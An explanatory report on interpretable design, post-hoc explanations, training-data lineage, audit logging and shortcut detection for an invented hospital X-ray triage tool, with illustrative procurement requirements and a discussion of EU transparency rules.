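*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, the explanation could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

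Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead readers about how the model produces them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

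Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. For predicting reoffending, a three-rule model based on age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

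An X-ray has pixels instead of such columns. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

One way to give an image model meaningful columns is a concept bottleneck. The model first estimates a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those alone:

$$x\rightarrow c\rightarrow y$$

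Here *x* is the input, *c* the concepts and *y* the output. In the X-ray case, the concepts might include "visible edge of a collapsed lung" and "chest drain". The radiologist could then see that a drain accounted for most of a high score, and discount the score.

The triage company could fit such a layer on top of its frozen encoder, but someone would have to label the concepts. At one minute a film, that would take 200 hours for the 12,000 labelled films. A person could then follow the step from concepts to score, but not the earlier step, in which the software would still estimate each concept from 768 unnamed numbers.

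A strict bottleneck also discards any information the chosen concepts don't capture. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), this often reduces accuracy. Some newer designs therefore add an unnamed channel for the remaining information. CB-LLM, for example, trains that channel not to carry information about the named concepts. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that language-model researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as an explicit design principle, years after similar work on images and tables.

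The most ambitious recent example is Steerling-8B, a language model that Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Just before the model picks a token, its score for each candidate *y* splits exactly into

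$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept *c* and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for.

The researchers set five conditions for calling such a model inherently interpretable. The concepts must take part in the computation and predict the effect of changes within a tolerance, and any changes to them must be of a kind that occurred in training. Their descriptions must be accurate, and together the concepts must account for at least a stated share of the output. A buyer can set numerical thresholds for most of these conditions, but not for a requirement that a model be "explainable".

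An exact sum can still mislead readers about the model if a label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. Similarly, a concept called "collapsed lung edge" could include information about the make of the X-ray machine, so the buyer has to test the labels as well as the sum.

Steerling's results suggest that interpretable design still reduces accuracy somewhat, but that the reduction need not grow with the model. When the researchers trained models with and without concepts using the same amount of computing, the concepts added a small penalty that stayed fixed across a thousandfold range of computing power. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. That gap reflects both the concepts and the smaller amount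 of training, so it does not measure the effect of interpretability alone.

These results are for text, so the hospital should ask bidders to run both designs on the same X-rays. Suppose the opaque version flags 90% of pneumothorax cases and the concept version flags 88%. In a hospital with 500 cases a year, the concept version would leave ten more patients unflagged. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many errors the concepts help staff catch, which only a trial with radiologists can show.

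### Explanations added afterwards

Most products on sale are opaque, so a hospital that insists on interpretable design may find nothing to buy. Explanations added afterwards can be used with existing products. Defenders of these explanations in Freyer and colleagues' review say they help people find biases and recognise unreliable suggestions. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, also give legal reasons for wanting interpretability alongside empirical testing. Courts developed medical negligence law around human decisions, and opaque recommendations fit it badly.

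Critics reply that such explanations do less than is claimed for them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to build trust or reduce bias when clinicians use them to decide about individual patients. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, warn that a rule requiring explanations of opaque systems would in practice require these added explanations. Madsen and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which rewards good predictions but not parts that a person could read.

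Much of this criticism concerns the use of explanations in patient care. Some of the papers that Freyer and colleagues reviewed reject a general requirement but still consider added explanations useful during development, where an engineer can compare thousands of them and follow up a suspicion with a proper test. An engineer misled by a map loses an afternoon, but a radiologist has no time to run a test and may miss her patient's diagnosis.

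### Proof of performance, and the double standard

Freyer and colleagues trace the case for judging software only on its performance to the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that doctors routinely rely on treatments nobody can fully explain. Psychiatrists, for example, prescribe lithium because trials show that it works. On this view, if trial evidence is enough for a drug, requiring explanations of software holds it to a stricter standard than doctors. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, build a theory of trust on the same idea, arguing that a doctor can be justified in relying on a sufficiently reliable system without knowing how it works.

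Opponents reject the comparison with doctors and drugs. In Freyer and colleagues' review, some argue that doctors can at least give useful information about their decisions, and that hidden factors are more likely to distort the evidence for software than for drugs. Unlike lithium, which is the same substance in every hospital, an X-ray model may also behave differently on another machine or after an update. A flaw in a shared encoder reaches every customer at once, while a radiologist's bad habit affects only her own patients. These differences justify treating software differently, but they mostly support repeated local testing, and only some support requiring explanations.

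*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes having good reason to believe an output from being morally justified in acting on it. A reliable triage score might be good evidence about a film without settling how long it is fair to make a patient wait.

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) accepts opaque tools only when a patient is in dire straits or when the doctor can confirm the result independently. The X-ray tool partly meets the second condition. A radiologist can confirm a flag by looking at the film, but she cannot confirm a low score until she reaches that film, when its reading has already been delayed.

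Performance figures can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1990s, researchers found that models predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but it would have been dangerous to use it as a reason to send them home. Advocates of interpretable models cite this case because reading a model exposed the problem. Advocates of testing can reply that the developers tested the model for a purpose other than the intended one. Both are right, but testers would have needed to know what to look for to catch the problem.

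Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares all three approaches and finds interpretability by design the most promising. This hospital, which is buying an existing tool, should probably require good performance on its own films before the tool goes live, and require explanations mainly for auditors and investigators. It can invite bids for tools with a concept layer and pay more for one that loses little accuracy. Radiologists should see explanations only if a trial shows that they help.

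### Where explanations fit in a safety case

Safety engineers already keep two documents where this kind of evidence could go. A hazard log lists what could go wrong with a system and how its makers control each danger. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The English health service requires both for health software under the standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, but neither standard defines what explanations of an AI system should contribute.

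In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, independent researcher Gigiu (2025) proposes adding explanation evidence to existing documents at five points, from identifying hazards to monitoring after release. The proposal is not NHS policy. In a simulated example, an analysis of a sepsis warning system showed that it gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The team entered the risk of missing unusual cases in the hazard log and retrained the model.

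Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be read alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, but a few lines later calls them core safety evidence. The two descriptions are consistent if an explanation can be grounds for reporting a hazard but never enough to show that one has been resolved. A heat map centred on a chest drain is a good reason to investigate, but one centred on the lung does not prove that the tool is safe, because the map may be wrong. In the sepsis example, explanations of individual predictions helped confirm that retraining had worked. A stricter team would also have counted how many unusual cases the new model detected.

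Ward likewise describes interpretability as one way of providing assurance, and notes that some projects need it to explain an accident afterwards, while others cannot tolerate an accident and need it to predict behaviour in advance. The hospital needs it for both purposes, since it wants to prevent delays like the one with film 4471 and to investigate those that still occur.

### Eight requirements for the X-ray tool

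The requirements below are for the invented case, and their numbers are illustrative. A real buyer should set its own numbers based on how many cases it handles and how much harm an error does.

1. Operating records. An investigator needs to know what the tool did with a film and whether it would do so again, in order to decide whether the tool caused a delay. The hospital draws 300 films at random from the past year's log, and the company reruns each on the software version the log names. Illustrative pass mark: all 300 entries are complete and every score is within 0.001 of the original. If all 300 match, the true mismatch rate is very probably below 1%. On failure, the company releases no updates until it has repaired the archive.

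2. Lineage records. An auditor asks which data and base model went into the current version, to decide whether earlier test results still apply. The auditor picks 50 labelled training films and asks for the source hospital, machine, label and labeller of each, together with the encoder's version and a description of its pretraining data. Illustrative pass mark: complete answers for at least 49 films within two working days. On failure, the hospital treats the version as new and repeats its acceptance tests.

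3. Checks on the pretrained model. The auditor asks whether the tool still finds a pneumothorax when no chest drain gives it away, to decide whether it can go live. The hospital tests it on 300 films that show a pneumothorax and no drain. Illustrative pass mark: the tool flags enough of them that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 80%, which takes about 255 films. On failure, the tool does not go live. The same test applies to each new encoder version.

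4. Explanations of single outputs. The auditor asks whether heat maps mark the areas that drove the score, to decide whether a trial with radiologists is worthwhile. For 200 flagged films, the company states how far the score should fall if someone covers the highest-ranked area, and the auditor covers it. Illustrative pass mark: the prediction is within 0.10 of the actual fall for at least 180 films. On failure, the company switches the maps off.

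5. Stated reasoning, if the company later adds written reports. A radiologist asks whether the reasons in a report are the ones that mattered, to decide how much weight to give them. Testers add a misleading remark to 200 referral notes and find the cases where it changed the conclusion. Illustrative pass mark: the report mentions the remark in at least 95% of those cases, with at least 60 such cases to count. On failure, reports give findings without reasons.

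6. Traces to training data. After a missed finding, the investigator asks which labelled films pulled the score down, to decide which labels to recheck. For 100 test films, the company removes the 20 training films that its trace blames most and retrains the classifier, which is cheap with only 769 learned numbers. Illustrative pass mark: in at least 80 cases, the score rises more than it does after removing 20 random films with the same label. On failure, the company must call its results "similar films" and not "causes". Madsen and colleagues make the same distinction for Steerling, whose training-data search finds similar examples and makes no claim about influence.

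7. User tests. The hospital asks whether explanations help radiologists notice the tool's errors, to decide whether to display them. Twelve radiologists read 120 films with explanations and, some weeks later, without them, or in the opposite order. The tool is wrong on 30 of the films. Illustrative pass mark: radiologists catch more of these errors with explanations, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. On failure, they see only the flag.

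8. Audit access. An outside auditor asks whether the company's results hold on films the company has never seen, to decide whether the hospital should renew the contract. Once a year the auditor submits 1,000 films of the hospital's choosing to the deployed version. Illustrative pass mark: within five working days, the company returns every score and the encoder's 768 numbers for every film. On failure, the hospital may withhold payment and, after a second failure, end the contract.

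The triage company can meet several of these requirements only with the encoder company's help. A bidder that has not secured that help by contract should say so before signing, while the hospital can still choose another product.

A small hospital that cannot afford all eight should put operating records and audit access first, because nobody can recreate a missing log or a deleted encoder. If it keeps the films, the logs and a working copy of each version, it can still commission heat maps and data traces years later, perhaps with better methods.

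## Keeping records of data, model versions and operation

An investigator who reopens the case of film 4471 in 2028 will need to know what the software did that night and how the two companies built it. The log shows what the software did, and the lineage record lists the data, base model, training steps and versions that went into the release the hospital was running.

### Building a lineage record

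A lineage record begins with the sources of the data. For each batch, the company notes who supplied it, what dates it covers and which licence or agreement allows its use in training. If a hospital later withdraws permission, the company can find every model that used the hospital's films.

The record next lists each filter and how much it removed. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes how a public collection of three trillion tokens of English text was built. The web portion started as 175.1 terabytes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Language filtering and a first round of de-duplication cut it to 27.7 terabytes. Someone who knew only that the text came from Common Crawl would not know which sixth of it remained. Filters on medical images need the same documentation, because removing blurred images may exclude patients who were too breathless to hold still.

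The record should also state what the company counted as a duplicate. Two images of one patient taken an hour apart are different files but nearly identical. If one is in the training data and the other in the test set, the test is too easy. Soldaini and colleagues could also use their duplicate detector to find this kind of overlap. They load the test examples into it first, and it then flags any training document that matches one.

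Engineers identify files by their fingerprints, which are short codes that a hash function computes from files of any size. If two codes match, the files are almost certainly identical. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Saving a film again with different compression also changes its code, so fingerprints cannot find near-copies.

For each training run, the company records the code version, settings, dates and random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices), and keeps snapshots of the weights. The company that adapts the model also records the exact base model it used, its own labelled data, the test sets and every later change. The invented entry below is for an update that the triage company proposes to the hospital.

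| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Release | Triage tool 3.1, planned for February 2027 |
| Sources and licences | 912,000 chest X-rays from nine hospitals, 2012 to 2023; agreements allow commercial training |
| Filtering | Removed 61,000 side views and 9,000 unreadable films |
| De-duplication | Removed 42,000 exact copies, leaving 800,000 films; no search for near-copies |
| Data fingerprints | Pretraining films 9f3c…; labelled films c80e… |
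| Pretraining run | June 2026; code version 5.2; seed 17; 100 snapshots kept |
| Base model | Encoder 2.2, fingerprint 41d7… |
| Adaptation data | 12,000 labelled films, all of adults, from three hospitals; label file version 4 |
| Adaptation run | Classifier with 769 learned numbers; May 2025; encoder fingerprint 7ab2… |
| Evaluation set | 2,000 films from a fourth hospital; June 2025; encoder fingerprint 7ab2… |
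| Changes since 3.0 | Encoder 2.2 replaces 2.1; classifier unchanged |

The fingerprints show that release 3.1 contains encoder 41d7…, although the company trained and tested the classifier with the old encoder, 7ab2…. The new encoder turns the same film into 768 different numbers, but the classifier still applies the weights it learned for the old ones. If the two encoders are similar, the tool will seem to work, but it could still miss a pneumothorax. For example, if the sum inside the classifier (*w·z + b*) falls from 1.0 to 0.6 for a film that shows one, the score falls from 0.73 to 0.65 and the tool no longer flags the film. The test results do not cover this combination of encoder and classifier, so the hospital should refuse the update until the company has retrained and retested the classifier. Version numbers alone would not reveal the mistake if the encoder company had replaced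 the file without changing its number.

Existing types of document can hold parts of this record: a datasheet describes a dataset, a model card describes a model, and a machine-readable bill of materials lists a product's components in a format such as CycloneDX or SPDX. Software can compare the bills of materials for two releases, which would catch the encoder mismatch automatically. Buyers can't count on finding any of these documents. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

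### When the pretraining company discloses little

The upper half of that entry depends on the encoder company's cooperation, and makers of large general models often disclose far less than it requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the team made several indicators stricter in 2025, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power used to train its models in 2024 but not in 2025.

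Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, which an auditor needs to know before trusting a benchmark score. Business customers may learn more, since the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures on the data, labour and computing behind their models. The index covers general-purpose developers, so it is only a rough guide to what a specialist X-ray company would disclose.

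EU law now requires companies to publish a minimum amount of information about the data used to train general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a company to name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and to list the top 10% of the internet domains it crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A company that uses commercially licensed data need only say so and state the type of data.

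The form asks for the amount of data only in three broad bands. An X-ray encoder probably falls outside these rules, but if the encoder company filled in the form voluntarily, it could tick "Less than 1 million images" for its 800,000 films, and so could a company with 8,000.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) shows how little a completed form can contain. OpenAI ticks the largest band for text, images, audio and video. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without giving the version. Where the form requires a list of domains, OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. The Commission's notice specifies a list of names, although OpenAI could argue that the notice also allows a "summarised narrative form".

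Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab grade these summaries. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five, one of which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. Apertus, a Swiss public model, scored highest for transparency at 92.9%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest at 33.3%. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules in August. By early December the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still seemed to lack one. Enforcement appears to have increased the number of summaries more than their detail, since the tracker gives GPT-5.5 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complained that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

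Even a high grade means only that a company filled in the form well. Bria AI, which trains its image model on licensed data, earned an A for usefulness partly because the form requires so little information about such data. The Commission can fine a company for a deficient summary, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. California has its own disclosure law, but the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were just as general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

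By contrast, anyone can download Dolma, a training dataset for fully open models, rerun its filters and search it for a sentence. Companies release only the weights of most models they call open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A company can't publish patients' X-rays as freely as web text, but it could still publish its filters, its counts and the makes of X-ray machine used.

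If the encoder company refuses to publish anything, the triage company and the hospital can still negotiate to get a lot of information privately. The fingerprint of the weights shows whether a later file is the same, without revealing anything about the training films. The hospital can send fingerprints of its test films and ask how many match those of the training films, so neither side has to hand over an image. An auditor could inspect the full record under a confidentiality agreement, and the encoder company could deposit a copy with a third party, to be opened after a serious incident or a bankruptcy. The triage company can in any case keep a complete record from the day it receives the weights.

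### Checking claims about training data from outside

If the encoder company states that it never trained on this hospital's films, the hospital could try a membership test, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in the training data. The test relies on models' tendency to do better on examples they trained on. With this kind of encoder, the hospital could cut two crops from a film and measure how closely their representations agree. Unusually close agreement would suggest that the film was in the training set.

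It is hard to know what counts as unusual. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that such a test is convincing only if its false positive rate is known, meaning how often it would wrongly indicate that a model had been trained on the film. Measuring that rate requires copies of the same model trained without the film. An outsider can't make these copies, because it does not know the rest of the training data and usually could not afford the training. Using the hospital's newest films for comparison would not solve the problem, because they may come from a new machine and score differently for that reason alone.

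Membership inference tests also often mistake close neighbours of training examples for training examples, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often it fails on those neighbours. In the X-ray case, the test could flag a patient's second film as training data when only the first had been used.

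Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model was trained on particular data: planted canary examples, watermarked data, and getting the model to reproduce training data. A canary works because its owner chooses it at random. Suppose a hospital picks one of 1,000 faint patterns and adds it to the research copies of films it supplies. After training, the hospital tests the encoder on all 1,000 patterns. If the encoder company never used those films, the chosen pattern has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the strongest response. But the hospital has to plant the pattern before training, and the test can't show whether the company used anyone else's films. Reproduction suits text better, since an encoder that returns 768 numbers doesn't output images.

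An auditor needs records from the training itself to show that a company used only the data it listed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses the term "training transcript" for the settings, data and weight snapshots. Rerunning the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, and a dishonest company might still be able to construct a false transcript that ends in the same weights.

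*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a check that takes less computation, in which an auditor reruns only selected stretches of training. The auditor starts from one snapshot, trains on the listed data up to the next and compares the result with the recorded snapshot. The auditor also has to check the starting weights, in case the company had already trained them on undisclosed data. If the company misreported the data in ten of a run's 100 stretches, an auditor who reran 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten.

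*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two safeguards. The company commits to its random seed in advance, so it can't pick a convenient one later. The auditor also checks whether the model briefly improved on each example just after training on it. If it didn't, the company may not have used that example when it said it did. In the paper's experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks from earlier research on verifying training.

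These checks need the company's help, so they are not fully independent. They are most practical for small models, and an encoder the size of RAD-DINO is small enough for an auditor to rerun part of its training. The hospital could ask for a verifiable record of the next encoder version. If the company kept no snapshots of an encoder it has already trained, the hospital has to rely on the company's word.

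### What a log needs for a replay

The law requires logs but doesn't specify most of what they must contain. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the AI Act uses the word "traceability" only once in the article on logging and never defines it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding compliance gaps, offers a usable minimum for log contents, which includes the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. It also checks that logs identify the software version well enough for someone to reproduce the result.

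To replay a medical decision, an investigator needs somewhat more. This is the full invented entry for film 4471.

| Field | Entry (invented) | Use to the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Archive number 4471; fingerprint e52b… | Find the film and confirm that nobody has altered it |
| Time | Received 02:14:07; scored 02:14:09 | Put events in order |
| Model | Release 3.0; encoder 2.1, fingerprint 7ab2… | Run the same model and find its lineage record |
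| Software and hardware | Image preparation 1.8; server type B | Rule out causes outside the model |
| Settings | Flag at 0.70 or above | Reproduce the rule in force that night |
| Representation | 768 stored numbers | Separate encoder faults from classifier faults |
| Output | Score 0.31; no flag | Compare with the replay |
| Explanation shown | None | Establish what the radiologist could see |
| Human action | Reader 07 opened the film at 06:14 and reported a pneumothorax at 06:19 | Measure the delay |

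The encoder's fingerprint links the log to the lineage record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls such a chain "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through the model's output to the decision, the action and its effect.

Basic logging takes little work. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a company added it to a language-model product in about 32 person-hours, but the logs recorded only the customer organisation, not the individual user. Similar logs for the X-ray tool would show that someone at the hospital had opened film 4471, but not who.

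The provider should not be able to rewrite the log after an accident. One safeguard is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The hospital should hold its own copy, since a provider with the only copy could rebuild the whole chain.

### Why a replay may not match

The same film can get a slightly different score even from the same version of the model. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they can add in a different order depending on the chip, the software library or how many films they process at once.

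These differences are usually tiny, but they matter near a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a film that scored 0.6996 might score 0.7003 in a replay. The change is within a tolerance of 0.001, but the film would now be flagged when it originally wasn't. The log must therefore store the flag itself, so that investigators don't have to infer it from a new score.

Larger differences usually have other causes, such as an archive that has compressed the film since the original run. Language models add deliberate randomness when they choose words, so the log for a report-writing assistant should include the random seed and the sampling settings. It should also include everything the assistant received, such as the patient's earlier films. If the model runs on a supplier's server, the supplier may change it without changing its name. A stored representation helps to locate the cause of a difference.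 If its 768 numbers match the new ones but the scores differ, the fault lies in the classifier or its settings.

### Privacy and retention

Logging everything would make replays easier but create another store of patient data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose private records and workers' actions to developers and auditors who don't need them. It calls for limits on what logs are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and for a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. A log of when Reader 07 opened each film could also be used to measure how fast she works.

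The hospital can limit the damage by keeping the film in its archive and logging only the film's reference and fingerprint. *Traccia* (2026), a logging platform, fingerprints inputs and outputs and removes sensitive details before a record leaves the system. But removing a detail that the model used would make an exact replay impossible, so the hospital needs to keep the original. It should also treat the 768 numbers as patient data, since someone might be able to match them to a known film.

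The AI Act requires the provider to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. For a triage tool, the appropriate period may be years. Limited storage is a weak reason to delete records early. The 768 numbers for each film take up about 3 kilobytes, so a hospital with 100,000 films a year would need about 300 megabytes a year for them. An encoder with 87 million weights takes up roughly 350 megabytes per version. The film, the log entry and the working model should all have the same retention period, because a replay needs all three.

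### What passes between the person and the machine

A complete log of inputs and outputs can still omit the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from a person's failure to check or correct the system. It proposes that logs also record who held authority at each stage, when someone checked the system, how people corrected misunderstandings and who owned the final decision. Another proposed field compares the role the provider declared for the system with its actual role.

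The paper also concludes that ordinary system logs don't satisfy Article 12 for such work. This is harder to accept, because *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reads the article's purposes for logs as applying to the system as a whole, not to each exchange with a user. The case that ordinary logs are insufficient is stronger under the separate duty of human oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the logging duty and still fail to show that anyone could have overseen the decision in question.

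The provider declared that the tool moves urgent films up the list and leaves the rest in their normal order. Suppose the night's other log entries show that reader 07 opened eleven unflagged films that had arrived after 02:14 before she opened film 4471. In that case, the films were not read in their normal order, and the low score explains only part of the four-hour wait. Perhaps the list software pushed low scores to the bottom, or perhaps the night staff had started to treat "no flag" as "can wait until morning". If the log had recorded only "score 0.31, no flag", the investigator would have looked for the whole cause inside the model.

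## Checking what a pretrained model relies on

The night staff's reading order may explain part of the wait for film 4471, but the score of 0.31 still needs an explanation. The fault could be in the triage company's classifier or the encoder underneath it, and the encoder is harder to check. Heat-map methods for classifiers start from one number with a known meaning, such as a pneumothorax score, and divide it among the pixels. Software could also show which pixels raised one of the encoder's 768 numbers, but nobody knows what that number stands for.

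People can judge a comparison more easily. If an encoder gives two films similar representations, someone can ask what the films have in common and whether it is medically relevant. Sometimes the shared feature is irrelevant even though the films belong together. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. As *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small changes in his handler's posture and expression. Hans's answers were correct, so asking him more sums in the same way would not have revealed this.

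### Explaining a similarity

A common measure of how alike two films are to an encoder is the dot product of their representations:

$$s(x,x')=\sum_k z_k z'_k$$

Here $z_k$ and $z'_k$ are the *k*-th numbers that the encoder returns for films *x* and *x'*. Many simple classifiers on a frozen encoder in effect score a new film by its similarity to the labelled films $x_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, s(x,x_i)+\theta$$

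where the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant θ come from training. If films with chest drains have similar representations, the labelled pneumothorax films that show a drain will raise the score of any new film with a drain.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed a method called BiLRP that splits a similarity into contributions from pairs of features, one from each input. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from one number at the end of a network and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for every number in both representations and combines the results:

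$$R_{ij}=\sum_k r_{ik}\, r'_{jk}$$

In this formula, $r_{ik}$ is the contribution of square *i* of the first film to the *k*-th number, and $r'_{jk}$ is the corresponding contribution of square *j* of the second film. $R_{ij}$ is what the two squares jointly contribute to the similarity.

Suppose an encoder returns two numbers for each film, (2, 1) for film A and (3, 1) for film B, so the similarity is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. In film A, lettering in the corner contributes 1.8 of the first number and the lung contributes 0.2. In film B, the lettering contributes 2.5 and the lung 0.5. The second number comes entirely from the lung in both films. BiLRP divides the 7 as follows.

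| | Lettering in film B | Lung in film B |
|---|---|---|
| Lettering in film A | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Lung in film A | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The two pieces of lettering account for 64% of the similarity, so an inspector should worry even if both films show the same disease.

The entries add up to the similarity whenever the shares of each number add up to that number. Eberle and colleagues proved that this holds for networks that set negative signals to zero and have no constant terms. Many real networks have constant terms, so the sum may be only approximate. Even a correct total can be divided among the wrong pairs. To test for this, the researchers trained a network to copy a hand-written similarity rule exactly, so they knew what the right explanation was.

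Hessian × Product is a simpler method than BiLRP and also needs no labels. It multiplies two pixel values by how strongly the similarity responds when both pixels change together. Engineers can run it with ordinary neural-network software, but its results become noisy in deep networks, and BiLRP did better when the two were compared. A third method, integrated Jacobians, averages a network's sensitivities over a series of inputs that lead up to the real one. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes it alongside BiLRP, which researchers have also applied to text encoders. For an encoder with 768 outputs, BiLRP needs 1,536 runs of LRP per pair of films, which is practical for a few hundred pairs but not for every film a hospital takes.

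### X-rays, trucks and fish

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in several pretrained models. The figures below come from their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

In the medical experiment, the team imitated the early months of the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed. They combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which showed COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which did. They then trained a linear classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match radiology images with their captions.

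The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracies on films with and without COVID-19. It classified every NIH film correctly. On the GitHub films, its balanced accuracy was only 75.2%, and it misclassified 10 of the 25 films without COVID-19 (40%) as positive. With so few films, the true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 59%.

BiLRP suggested that this happened because the model matched COVID-19 films by lettering and other annotations on the images, not by the lungs. Heat maps of the classifier then showed that it treated marks in the top right corner as evidence against COVID-19. The NIH films had such marks in a consistent place. The GitHub films without COVID-19 had different marks, and the classifier often grouped these films with the COVID-19 ones. An inspector could have seen the reliance on lettering without knowing which film came from which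 source.

It is less clear how much of this was due to PubMedCLIP. Every NIH film was negative, so recognising NIH films would have helped any classifier trained on this mixture. The team did not compare PubMedCLIP with a fully supervised model on the X-rays, but they did report fully supervised models for ordinary photographs of eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

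| Classifier built on | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised model | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

CLIP, the general model that PubMedCLIP is derived from, matched photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the team pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test photographs, the CLIP classifier's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, and 55.1% of its errors were other trucks labelled as garbage trucks. The other classifiers' results barely changed.

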